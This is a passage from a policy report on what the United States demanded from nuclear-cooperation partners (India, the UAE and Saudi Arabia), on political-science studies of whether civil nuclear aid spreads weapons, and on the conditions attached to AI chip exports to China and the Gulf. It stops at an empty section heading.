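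Robert Einhorn, a former American nonproliferation official, told Congress in 2005 that the new safeguards would be mainly symbolic unless India stopped producing material for weapons. That is a little harsh, because inspections ensured that imported reactors and fuel did not contribute directly to bombs. But he was right that only a limit on the military programme could solve the problem of fungibility. Sokolski suggested a more modest limit, in which India would promise not to increase its weapons production and the United States would review both its civilian and military programmes every year. India made no such promise. If it had, American intelligence agencies would have had to judge whether India was keeping it, because the IAEA had no access to the military plants.

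## 2008–2026: Results in India and the terms given to later buyers

India carried out the separation plan. Its safeguards agreement took effect in May 2009, and by the end of 2014 it had opened to inspectors all 14 power reactors it had promised to open. It shut down CIRUS on the last day of 2010. Its limited Additional Protocol took effect in 2014, five years after India signed it. In 2019 the government said it would add four more reactors to the inspected list, two of Russian design and two of Indian design. The eight power reactors that India excluded from inspection in 2006 are still closed to inspectors. India has not tested a nuclear device since 1998.

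The commercial results were much less even. India soon got its uranium, but American companies are still waiting for a reactor order.

### Uranium, reactors and the liability law

France sold India 300 tonnes of uranium soon after the suppliers' decision, and Russia contracted to deliver 2,000 tonnes as fuel pellets. Kazakhstan agreed in 2009 to supply about 2,100 tonnes, and later another 5,000 for 2015 to 2019. Even Canada, which had cut India off after the 1974 test, signed a contract in 2015 for about 2,700 tonnes. India's reactors ran at about 50% of capacity in 2008–09 and about 80% four years later. The imports account for only part of that increase, because new Indian mines also contributed.

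In 2008 India told the United States that it intended to buy at least 10,000 megawatts of American reactors, and it set aside two coastal sites for them. But no American company has sold India a reactor since, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns for stricter nuclear controls. Russia gained more from the exemption that American diplomats won. It began building two more reactors at Kudankulam in 2017 and another two in 2021.

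American companies blamed India's liability law. Reactor suppliers normally expect the plant's operator to bear all the liability for an accident. India's Parliament had reason to be less generous to them. In 1984, a gas leak at an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal had killed thousands of people, and the victims had received little compensation. The law Parliament passed in 2010 limited the operator's liability to 15 billion rupees, then about $320 million. But the operator could recover the money from the supplier if defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident. Another clause seemed to expose suppliers to ordinary lawsuits.

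In 2015 the two governments announced an Indian insurance pool to cover the risk. The next year they set a target of June 2017 for signing a contract for six Westinghouse reactors, but Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017 after huge cost overruns on the reactors it was building in the United States. So the liability law was probably not the only obstacle. Russia signed contracts while the law was in force, though a state-owned company can accept risks that private shareholders would not accept.

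India replaced the law with the SHANTI Act in December 2025. Under the new act, an operator can claim against a supplier only if their contract allows it or if somebody caused the damage on purpose. The act also lets private companies own and run nuclear plants, while the government keeps control of enrichment and reprocessing. The change to supplier liability removed the American companies' main legal complaint 17 years after the agreement, but they had still not made a sale by September 2026.

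The United States was quicker to keep its promises. In July 2010 it signed an arrangement that let India reprocess American-supplied fuel at two new inspected plants, as Kerr and Nikitin describe. India has had little use for the arrangement because it has no American reactors to fuel.

### What happened to India's arsenal

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 and 180 at the start of 2025, an increase of about seven a year. Outside estimates of its weapons-grade plutonium rose more slowly, from about 500 kilograms in 2006 to about 700 in the early 2020s. The later amount would be about 4 kilograms for each of the 180 warheads.

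India could have made the extra 200 kilograms without importing any uranium. Over 16 years, that is about 12 kilograms a year, which is less than Dhruva alone can produce. It is also far below the additional 60 to 100 kilograms a year that Mian and colleagues thought India could make by running a power reactor on freed uranium.

However, this comparison is weaker than it looks. Outsiders can only estimate India's plutonium from the expected output of CIRUS and Dhruva, so they would miss any that came from an uninspected power reactor. There is no public evidence that India used one this way, but the estimates would be the same if it had.

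India probably now has the surplus of uranium that the physicists warned about. They calculated that, with imports, it would need 375 tonnes of its own uranium a year. A new mine in the Kadapa district opened in 2012, and industry estimates put national production at around 400 tonnes a year for much of that decade and about 600 by 2021. India could be using the difference for weapons, storing it or burning it in power stations. The fast breeder reactor at Kalpakkam, which worried American officials most, was supposed to start in 2010 but was still not running at the end of 2025.

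The agreement gave India more electricity and more freedom to build bombs, but nobody has shown that India used that freedom. The growth of its arsenal may have had more to do with its neighbours than with the agreement. Pakistan's arsenal grew almost as fast as India's, from about 60 warheads in 2008 to about 170 in 2025, without any exemption from the suppliers' rules.

### Pakistan, China and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

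In 2006 the committee that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons warned that the agreement would let India make much more material for bombs, and said Pakistan would meet its own needs. Pakistan then had one working plutonium reactor, at Khushab, and by about 2015 it had four. It had started building the second several years before Bush and Singh's announcement, so the agreement did not begin this expansion, though it may have encouraged Pakistan to continue.

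The agreement also gave Pakistan an argument against limits on producing nuclear material for weapons. In May 2009 the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 countries in Geneva, agreed to start negotiating a treaty to ban this production, and India had already promised to support such a treaty. The conference works by consensus, and Pakistan has blocked the talks ever since. Pakistan says a ban on new production would lock in India's larger stocks, and that the suppliers' exemption lets India enlarge them further. It had already raised the problem of existing stocks in the 1990s, so it might have objected anyway. Its refusal lets India support the treaty without having to stop production.

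After the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India in 2008, China supplied more reactors to Pakistan. The group, which China joined in 2004, forbids such sales. The United States had asked the group for India's exemption, but China went ahead without asking, saying that an older contract covered further reactors at Chashma. Two of these started up in 2016 and 2017, followed by two much larger ones at Karachi in 2021 and 2022. Work on another at Chashma began at the end of 2024. Inspectors can visit all of them under item-specific safeguards. The Indian exemption made American objections easier to dismiss, but it did not cause the sales, because China had been helping Pakistan since long before 2008.

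The exemption did not make India a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. President Obama supported its membership in 2010, and India applied in May 2016, as did Pakistan. At a meeting in Seoul that June, China insisted that members should belong to the Nonproliferation Treaty. Existing members decide by consensus, so China's objection was enough to keep India out, and India is still not a member in 2026. If India joined before Pakistan, it could block Pakistan's application in the same way.

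### The United Arab Emirates and the "gold standard"

A few months after India received its exemption, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted stricter terms than American law required. It signed its 123 agreement with the United States in May 2009, and the agreement took effect that December.

Under an ordinary 123 agreement, the buyer can enrich or reprocess without American consent if it uses no American material or equipment. The UAE promised to have no enrichment or reprocessing on its territory. If it breaks that promise, the United States can end the cooperation and demand its material and equipment back. The UAE also had to bring an Additional Protocol into force, which it did in December 2010, before the United States would license any nuclear exports. A State Department spokesman called the UAE agreement "the gold standard" in 2010.

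The UAE had decided on most of this before it signed. In a policy paper published in April 2008, it renounced enrichment and reprocessing at home to reassure other governments about a new nuclear programme in the Gulf. It had no enrichment plant to give up, and it could buy fuel abroad. The American negotiators made this voluntary policy binding, which was worth doing but is weak evidence of their leverage.

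In December 2009 the UAE chose a South Korean consortium rather than an American company to build four reactors at Barakah for about $20 billion. All four were running by 2024. The United States still had some influence over the project because the Korean design contained American technology and Westinghouse supplied parts of the plant.

The UAE can also ask to revise its terms if the United States gives another country in the region more favourable ones.

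Few other countries followed the UAE's example. The Obama administration decided in 2013 not to demand the same promise from every buyer. Taiwan, which depends on the United States for its security, did make it. Vietnam's 2014 agreement has only a political statement in its preamble that the country intends to buy its fuel on the international market. Of the 26 agreements in force, only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet the gold standard, according to Menton (2026) in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary. The United States has been more consistent about the Additional Protocol. Menton notes that only Argentina and Brazil among its partners lack one, and they have their own regional inspection system.

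### What Saudi Arabia agreed to

Saudi Arabia and the United States discussed nuclear cooperation on and off from 2012. The Saudi government refused to renounce enrichment or adopt the Additional Protocol. The country has belonged to the Nonproliferation Treaty since 1988 and has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. But until 2024, a protocol for countries with very little nuclear material suspended most of the agreement's procedures. In 2018, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would do the same as soon as possible.

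The two energy ministers signed a 30-year agreement on 20 and 22 July 2026, and it contains neither of the conditions that Saudi Arabia had resisted. In place of a ban on enrichment, it sets out steps towards it:

- The two governments will spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes commercial sense.
- After that, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement if both governments consent in writing.
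- The limit is 5% uranium-235, which could rise to 20% after a second study.

Menton points out that the text does not oblige the United States to transfer enrichment technology. Trump has said that there will be no enrichment, and his energy secretary, Chris Wright, sees no near-term reason for it in a country with no power reactors. Still, the enrichment limits are high for a country that has threatened to build a bomb. The 2015 agreement held Iran to 3.67%, and enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed for a weapon.

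Two accompanying letters remain secret. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the study does not favour enrichment, Saudi Arabia will be free after ten years to pursue it alone or with another country. If that is right, the agreement delays Saudi enrichment but does not prevent it.

A separate safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out, replaces the Additional Protocol. The IAEA's board must approve it before any joint nuclear work begins. Saudi Arabia would have to declare its nuclear fuel cycle plans for the next ten years, describe the buildings where cooperation takes place and update this information every year. Inspectors could visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already on the site, and take environmental samples there.

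These rights apply only at "covered sites", where the two countries work together. If a visit leaves a question open, the agreement requires consultations but does not clearly give inspectors access anywhere else. In a November 2026 brief for the Arms Control Association, Kimball and colleagues list other missing measures, including visits to uranium mines and to centrifuge workshops that hold no nuclear material. This leaves open the gap that Iraq exploited. Under the new arrangement, inspectors would be good at noticing the misuse of an American centrifuge but much worse at finding a Saudi one in another building.

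The American government's legally required proliferation assessment says that the agreement "contains strong nonproliferation terms". It acknowledges that the crown prince's statements were "concerning" but points to Saudi Arabia's repeated commitments to the treaty. It also notes that the country lacks comprehensive export controls. The Arms Control Association complains that the assessment neither explains why Saudi Arabia rejects the Additional Protocol nor considers a rule that the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted in 2011 at American urging. Under that rule, buyers of enrichment technology should have an Additional Protocol or, until they do, other suitable safeguards worked out with the IAEA. The administration could argue that its new arrangement qualifies as such safeguards, but this exception was meant for Argentina and Brazil. The group's guidelines are not legally binding in any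 case.

### The review in Congress

Under a 2019 law, if a new partner has no Additional Protocol, the president must first report on why the agreement would serve American security, then wait 90 days before sending Congress the required assessment. The Trump administration filed its report in November 2025 and submitted the agreement on 24 August 2026. Congress then had 90 days to object, not counting its longer breaks.

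Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, both called for stricter terms before they supported the Saudi agreement. As a senator, Rubio wrote a bill with Edward Markey, who had criticized the agreement with China, that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept both gold-standard conditions. Risch called for the gold standard in November 2025. Rubio has since recommended the Saudi agreement to the president, and Risch has defended it as safe and transparent.

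Markey, now a senator, has not changed his mind. He and Senator Jeff Merkley introduced a resolution to block the Saudi nuclear agreement, which Markey called "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race", as Zengerle (2026) reports in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*. The Senate was due to vote on 8 December on whether to take up the resolution. Even if both chambers passed it, Trump would almost certainly veto it. WGAU's *Senate vote will test support for Trump's nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that the agreement can take effect on 14 December unless a resolution blocks it.

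It might not begin even then. The two governments must first confirm in an exchange of notes that they have met the requirements, and the White House insists that Saudi Arabia join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries have recognised Israel. Trump announced this condition, which is not in the text, a day after the signing. Saudi Arabia has long said that it would recognise Israel only in return for a clear path to a Palestinian state.

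Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November's elections. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) explains that the next Congress could make the agreement hard to carry out. Congress might attach conditions to exports, as it did with China in 1985, although Trump could veto those too.

### Why the terms differed

| | India, 2008 | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
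|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Keeps them | None | None, but threatens to match Iran |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | Keeps both | Gives up both | May enrich later, with American consent |
| Inspections | Listed civilian facilities | All nuclear material, with the Additional Protocol | All nuclear material, with extra access at joint sites only |
| American reactors ordered | None | None | None so far |

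Competition from other suppliers explains part of the pattern. Saudi Arabia asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, but no American ones, to bid on its first two large reactors. Russia and China usually demand less than the United States, so Saudi Arabia could refuse the Additional Protocol and still buy reactors. Supporters of the agreement say it will keep this business from going to China or Russia. The Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises a "multi-billion-dollar partnership" with extensive access for American companies.

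That access is less certain than it sounds. Saudi Arabia agreed to work with "qualified suppliers", but these can include any company that both governments accept, and one of the secret letters reportedly allows foreign companies that offer better terms. The Bush administration made similar promises about India. American reactors are also likely to be expensive and slow to build, and a 123 agreement doesn't address either problem.

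Competition does not explain the US concession on enrichment very well, because the United States had less to fear from its rivals on enrichment than on reactors. Neither Russia nor China has given Saudi Arabia the technology, and Menton sees little sign that either wants to. Russia's state nuclear company prefers to sell fuel for the lifetime of its reactors, and a buyer that made its own would not need that fuel.

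Political favour is a better explanation. The Biden administration was already open to a nuclear agreement, partly because Saudi Arabia demanded one in return for recognising Israel, according to Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement*. The Trump administration also wants that recognition, along with investment and closer ties with Saudi Arabia, which is buying American AI chips too. Washington's hope that India would be a counterweight to China had a similar effect. In both cases the United States relaxed its nuclear terms to gain something outside the nuclear field, and the buyer knew how much Washington wanted it.

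The effect of precedent is harder to measure. The United States kept getting the Additional Protocol from new partners for almost two decades after the Indian exemption, so one exception did not ruin its policy. India was also unusual because it was outside the treaty and already had the bomb. Saudi Arabia looks much more like an ordinary buyer, so other countries can more easily request the same terms. The UAE has a contractual right to ask for a revision. In November 2025 Trump dropped long-standing American opposition to South Korean enrichment, and the two governments are negotiating how much to allow, though without American technology.

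Iran may be the most important case. It has long objected to restrictions that other countries without nuclear weapons do not face, and the United States wants it to accept the Additional Protocol and stop enriching uranium for 15 to 20 years. Iran's negotiators can now ask why it should agree to these terms when Saudi Arabia, its main regional rival, does not have to accept either one. The United States can fairly reply that Saudi Arabia, unlike Iran, has not been caught hiding nuclear work, but the purpose of the Additional Protocol is to find out whether a country is hiding such work.

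## 2009–2017: Statistical tests of whether civil nuclear aid restrains weapons programmes

The effect of a single nuclear agreement is hard to judge because nobody knows what the buyer would have done without it. India might have built just as many warheads with its own uranium, and the UAE might have avoided enrichment whatever the United States asked. Political scientists have therefore compared many countries to see whether those that received civil nuclear help later sought or built bombs more often than the rest.

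Statistical tests of whether civil nuclear aid restrains weapons programmes have produced conflicting results. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that peaceful nuclear aid makes weapons programmes more likely. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) concluded that countries with nuclear power have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons.

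### The evidence that aid spreads weapons

Fuhrmann compiled more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, between two countries to share nuclear technology, material or knowledge for peaceful purposes. Countries that received such aid were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also faced a military threat. The link held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear aid is "proliferation-proof", and used India and Pakistan as examples.

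Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied a much smaller set of transfers, those of sensitive technology and material such as enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and bomb designs. He also measured a narrower outcome, whether a country acquired nuclear weapons. Nine countries did so between 1945 and 2000, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. France, for example, built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design and let Israeli scientists watch French tests. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for similar help, but both refused, and it never acquired a bomb.

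Kroenig's statistical analysis, which included the other countries, also found that countries receiving sensitive nuclear help were more likely to get the bomb. This is to be expected, since a country that receives a bomb design has less left to do. Suppliers also often wanted the recipient to succeed. The Soviet Union, for example, helped China partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland. Such cases support strict controls on enrichment and reprocessing, but they are poor evidence about what happens when a seller offers power reactors and wants to prevent a bomb.

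Even sensitive help can achieve less than might be expected from the equipment supplied. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, cites research by Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng, who found that Soviet technicians in China kept much of their practical knowledge to themselves.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined the IAEA's technical cooperation projects since 1972. According to Miller, they linked the agency's help with the nuclear fuel cycle to a higher chance of a weapons programme. This is awkward for the IAEA because it also inspects for diversion. But a government already considering a bomb would have had good reason to ask for such help, so the link may partly reflect an interest in weapons that came before the help.

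### What Miller's figures show

Miller asked whether countries that build nuclear power stations seek weapons more often than countries that don't. The data have one entry per country per year from 1954 to 2000, starting with the year the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid. Each entry records whether the country had a power reactor and whether it started a weapons programme the following year. The one-year gap reduces the chance that the data include governments that decided on a bomb first and then ordered a reactor as cover.

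The result depends on whether an unfinished reactor counts. The table gives Miller's raw yearly rates and the numbers of new weapons programmes they imply.

| What counts as nuclear power | Countries with it | Countries without it |
|---|---|---|
| A reactor in operation | 0.17% (1 in 592) | 0.25% (14 in 5,606) |
| A reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% (4 in 780) | 0.20% (11 in 5,418) |

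By the first definition, nuclear power was associated with slightly fewer weapons programmes, but the difference could easily be chance. By the second, the rate of weapons programmes was two and a half times as high with nuclear power. That result is borderline, because a gap that large would turn up about one time in ten even if reactors made no difference.

The higher rate is based on four countries. One is Iran, which began its weapons programme during its war with Iraq, when it had suspended work on its reactor at Bushehr. Miller found that without Iran, chance alone would produce a link as strong as the remaining one about one time in four.

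Raw rates can also mislead because rich, industrial countries are better able to build both reactors and bombs. Miller ran nine statistical models, using three measures of nuclear power. Some controlled for wealth and industry, and others for political factors, including rivalries, recent military disputes and alliances with nuclear-armed states. In seven of the models, countries with nuclear power were less likely to start a weapons programme, but the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of the nine. In the model that counted unfinished reactors as nuclear power and controlled for wealth and industry, the estimated odds of starting a programme were 40% higher with nuclear power, while industrial capacity multiplied the odds by more than seven.

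The adjusted results are the better guide, but they rest on only 15 new programmes in 47 years, so they could miss even a doubling of the risk. Miller acknowledges this weakness, but replies that if nuclear power had the strong effect many people expect, the estimates should at least be large and positive, and most were small and negative. By Miller's count, 28 countries had nuclear energy programmes and never seriously pursued a weapon. This is good evidence that power stations do not usually lead to bombs, but it does not rule out some added risk.

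The evidence on which weapons programmes succeed is even thinner. Of the 17 countries that pursued weapons after 1954, nine had nuclear power when their weapons programme ended, and four of those nine got the bomb (44%). Three of the other eight did (37.5%). Miller counts North Korea among the eight without nuclear power because the American-led consortium had stopped building its reactors before the first nuclear test. If North Korea moves to the other group, the success rates become 50% and 29%. Other researchers' lists of weapons programmes show no such advantage for countries with nuclear power, and some show a disadvantage.

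### Why the studies disagree

Fuhrmann and Miller measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, which may lead to very little. More than 20 of the countries on Fuhrmann's list signed one related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Miller left out research reactors such as CIRUS, where India made the plutonium for its 1974 test, so Miller's definition excludes the best-known case of peaceful aid that ended in a bomb.

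The two findings are therefore compatible. Miller suggests that training and a research reactor may give a country much of the knowledge it needs for a weapon without making it depend on anyone for long, while a power programme is larger and more visible and usually needs foreign fuel and parts for decades. This explanation fits the Indian case well.

Selection is a harder problem, because suppliers do not choose their partners at random. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* argues that they favour their allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, other democracies. This could distort the results in either direction. A state that shares an enemy with its supplier often faces security threats and might want a bomb with or without foreign help, which would make aid look more dangerous than it is. An ally under American protection has less need of a bomb, which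 would make aid look safer than it is.

Suppliers might also refuse to build reactors in the countries they trust least. Miller looked for examples and found that the United States and others had tried to deny reactors to Libya and Iran but succeeded only with Libya. The statistical models control for the most obvious differences between countries but cannot control for a government's private intentions, which probably affect both whether it asks for help and what it does afterwards.

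Other researchers have tested the earlier findings without settling the matter. Hymans reports that Philipp Bleek's models supported neither Fuhrmann's findings nor Kroenig's, and that some linked civil aid to a *lower* chance of getting the bomb. Bleek did not believe aid could have this effect and suspected the models had left out some other factor. Alexander Montgomery got a similar result and was more willing to accept it, partly because many countries are too badly organised to make good use of foreign technology.

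With so few cases, researchers who make different reasonable choices can get different answers. Miller notes that such studies have identified more than 30 supposedly significant predictors of nuclear weapons programmes. That is about twice the number of new programmes in Miller's data, which is a reason to be wary of all these predictors.

### Whether dependence on suppliers restrains a buyer

If nuclear power gives a country skills useful for building a bomb but does not make a bomb more likely, something must offset those skills. Miller proposes two restraints. The first is that a power programme attracts foreign attention, which makes a weapons programme beside it harder to hide. The second is that a power programme relies on foreign supplies that other countries can cut off.

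To test the first, Miller used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were pursuing weapons. The analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15% of the assessments of countries with nuclear power and in 52% of the others. They overestimated it in 48% of the assessments of countries with nuclear power and in 15% of the others. Power reactors seem to have made the analysts more suspicious but not much better informed, since they were right in 37% of the assessments of countries with nuclear power and in 33% of the others.

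A government that wants to apply pressure early may need only suspicion. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought that Iraq's chances of building a bomb by the 1990s depended on buying a foreign reactor. Iraq instead pursued enrichment in secret. But the sample is biased because officials decide which assessments to declassify. The gap is also no longer statistically significant if only working reactors count.

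Countries with nuclear power were also more likely to face US sanctions while pursuing weapons. The United States had sanctions in place in 29% of those years, compared with 9% for countries without nuclear power.

Miller's evidence for the second restraint comes from individual countries. A buyer of light-water reactors, the most common type, needs enriched fuel. In 2017 only 12 countries made the fuel rods, and all but one belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Taiwan imported more than 80% of its energy in the 1970s and planned to get half its electricity from reactors. When the United States objected to its nuclear activities in 1977, most officials at a meeting in Taiwan said they had to accept the American demands because the United States controlled the fuel. The United States made a similar threat to South Korea, and Canada warned that it would withhold power reactors unless South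 Korea gave up plans for a reprocessing plant. Taiwan and South Korea both abandoned their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

Sweden became dependent on American nuclear fuel almost by accident. It had planned a power industry based on natural-uranium reactors, which would produce plutonium for weapons as a by-product. By 1963 its nuclear officials had decided that light-water reactors made more financial sense. These needed American fuel, which came with American inspections. The United States had kept the fuel's price low partly to encourage this choice.

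These examples make the argument plausible, but all three countries were friendly with the United States. Taiwan and South Korea also relied on it for their defence, and American threats to withdraw military protection and aid probably worried them at least as much as the loss of fuel. Miller calls these easy cases for the theory and does not treat them as proof.

Dependence also failed to stop four countries with nuclear power from getting nuclear weapons. The United States never threatened France with sanctions. South Africa did face them, but its leaders believed that the sanctions were also about apartheid and would continue even if they gave up the weapons programme. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan but waived them when other interests seemed more important. So this leverage works only if the supplier is prepared to use it and the buyer believes that compliance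 will bring relief. US leverage has also weakened, as US companies had won export orders for only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide in 2017.

### How cooperation weakened Yugoslavia's programme

Hymans describes a restraint that the suppliers had not planned. Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, wanted the means to build a bomb, and both sides in the Cold War courted him with nuclear aid. The Soviet Union built a research reactor at Vinča, near Belgrade, and supplied the fuel without conditions. The United States provided another reactor and equipment for extracting plutonium on an experimental scale. Norwegian engineers taught the Yugoslavs to reprocess fuel, and in 1966 the scientists at Vinča separated their first small quantity of plutonium.

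On paper, this was the kind of aid that critics fear, but it also gave Yugoslav scientists training, friends and eventually jobs abroad. About 440 of them trained abroad during the 1950s. Most came home, but many of the best did not. Of the seven men who led the three main nuclear institutes in the programme's first decade, six had resigned by 1961 and four had left the country. In 1968 French visitors to Vinča found that a fifth of its scientific staff was working abroad.

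Scientists who stayed could use their foreign contacts as protection. Ivan Supek, who ran the institute in Zagreb, opposed the government's nuclear plans for years and used his international reputation to make himself hard to remove.

At a meeting in 1974, a few weeks after India's nuclear test, Tito ordered Yugoslav officials to build a bomb. Ivo Slaus, a physicist who was there, thought the order was either megalomania or a bluff. Less than a month later, Slaus left for a research post at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington. The project formally continued until 1987 but achieved almost nothing.

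Hymans attributes Yugoslavia's failure to build a bomb mainly to bad management, and argues that foreign aid made the problem worse by giving the most capable people a way to leave. He does not claim that Yugoslavia would have succeeded without the aid. How much the aid contributed is hard to determine, because the government also opened its borders around 1965 and halved the nuclear budget in 1966, and either change would have led scientists to leave.

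Yugoslavia also shows how much the statistics depend on classification. In Miller's data, it is one of the 28 countries with nuclear energy that never pursued a weapon, because the researcher who compiled the list judged that it had only explored the idea. But Hymans reports that four datasets all show Yugoslavia carrying out nuclear weapons activities for at least 15 years in total, and warns that such datasets are not definitive.

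Hymans expects the effect mainly in developing countries with small scientific communities and poorly run programmes. He excludes India and China, which have enough scientists to lose some and still benefit from their contacts abroad. A rival of China's size is very unlikely to lose its ability to build something because its researchers attend foreign conferences.

### Which countries might accept payment

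Suppliers have usually tried to stop the spread of enrichment and reprocessing by refusing to sell the technology or by threatening buyers. Other suppliers have made refusal less effective, and threatening an ally has serious drawbacks. *Atomic Inducements* (Volpe 2017) argues that the United States should instead consider offering allies and partners substantial political, economic and military help if they forgo the technology.

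Timing matters most in this argument, because an offer is likely to work only before a country has built capabilities that would be difficult or expensive to give up. Volpe therefore thought inducements were promising for newcomers such as Saudi Arabia and Jordan, but unlikely to work with the mature nuclear industries of Japan and South Korea. One danger is that a government may show interest in enrichment because it hopes to be rewarded for dropping it. Many developing countries would also resist a legally binding promise to give up something that Article IV appears to allow.

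Miller, by contrast, opposes demanding the "gold standard", the promise to renounce enrichment and reprocessing that the UAE made. Miller argues that the demand sends buyers to Russia and other less strict suppliers, so the United States loses a supplier's influence. Miller would rather the United States sell the reactors and discourage enrichment through quiet diplomacy and the threat of sanctions.

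Later events only partly support Volpe's argument. The UAE gave up enrichment early, which fits the argument, but it did so largely by its own choice. Saudi Arabia, also a newcomer, kept the option of enriching uranium. The Saudi case is not a fair test, because Washington accepted weaker terms instead of offering more for stronger ones, but it does suggest that being early is not enough if the buyer has a strong bargaining position.

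None of this research tests an offer to a rival that already has the dangerous capability. Fuhrmann, Kroenig and Miller asked whether countries start weapons programmes or acquire their first bombs. Miller excludes a country from the main comparison while its weapons programme continues, so China was already excluded when the United States offered reactors in 1985. These measures also cannot show whether an agreement slows the growth of an existing arsenal, or whether a nuclear-armed buyer keeps its promises. Taiwan and South Korea show that a dependent ally may give up a weapons programme to keep its fuel, but China had no American protection to lose and no power industry that needed American fuel.

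## 2022–2026: What the United States has asked for in return for AI chips

Since January 2026 the United States has been willing to sell fairly powerful AI chips to China on published conditions. This is close to the kind of offer to a rival that the nuclear studies could not test. The conditions are mostly meant to protect the supply of chips to American customers and to keep the exported chips away from the Chinese military. None of them limits what China does with chips it makes itself.

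### From refusal to quotas

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, equipment for making them and parts for supercomputers. Companies could apply for licences, but officials would normally refuse them. China could not obtain the chips by accepting limits, because the aim was to keep it behind technologically.

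The bureau defined the banned chips by their performance, so Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, designed slightly worse ones for China. In 2023 the bureau tightened the definition by setting a limit of 4,800 on total processing performance. This is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's next model for China, the H20, scored about 2,400, while the H200, which it sold elsewhere, scored about 15,800.

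In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much broader regulation, the AI diffusion rule. It required licences for chip exports almost everywhere but exempted 18 allies and partners, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarises. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, got no new access. Most other countries could each import up to about 50,000 advanced chips by 2027, and could double that limit by aligning their export controls and technology security with those of the United States.

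Companies could get more chips by becoming "validated end users" and meeting strict security standards for their data centres. A company seeking permission to build worldwide also had to keep at least three-quarters of its computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other country.

This policy resembled the nuclear exchange more than any other American chip policy did, since buyers who accepted more obligations could import more. But the obligations aimed to prevent theft and diversion, and did not restrict what kind of AI the buyer could develop.

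After chip companies and friendly governments protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, days before companies had to start complying. The exchange was therefore never tested. The bureau formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026.

### The Gulf agreements

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with one government at a time. In May 2025 it agreed with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) on a huge data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to prevent the diversion of American technology and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

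The United States had strong leverage in these deals. G42 had already removed Huawei's equipment to win American trust, and neither Gulf country could make comparable chips. The Gulf governments also promised investment, which had nothing to do with the risks of AI. As with the Saudi nuclear agreement, the United States was pursuing several aims, so the deals are weak evidence of how many safety conditions a buyer would accept for chips alone.

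### A share of the revenue

With China, the administration first asked for money. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, then reversed that decision in July. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licences, according to Associated Press' *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* (2026). The payment did not make the chips any safer in Chinese hands, so it did not address any danger that had justified stopping H20 sales in April.

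In December 2025 President Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States. The H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20.

The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government needed another way to collect its share. On 14 January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, but the new licensing rule, which took effect the next day, eased only exports from the United States and required a US laboratory to test the chips first. Chips for China therefore had to pass through the United States, where they became subject to the duty.

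Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that keeping China dependent on American chips was better than pushing it to make its own. Dependence restrained Taiwan's nuclear programme, but the United States was then prepared to cut off the supply, and Taiwan had no other supplier.

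### What Chinese buyers had to accept

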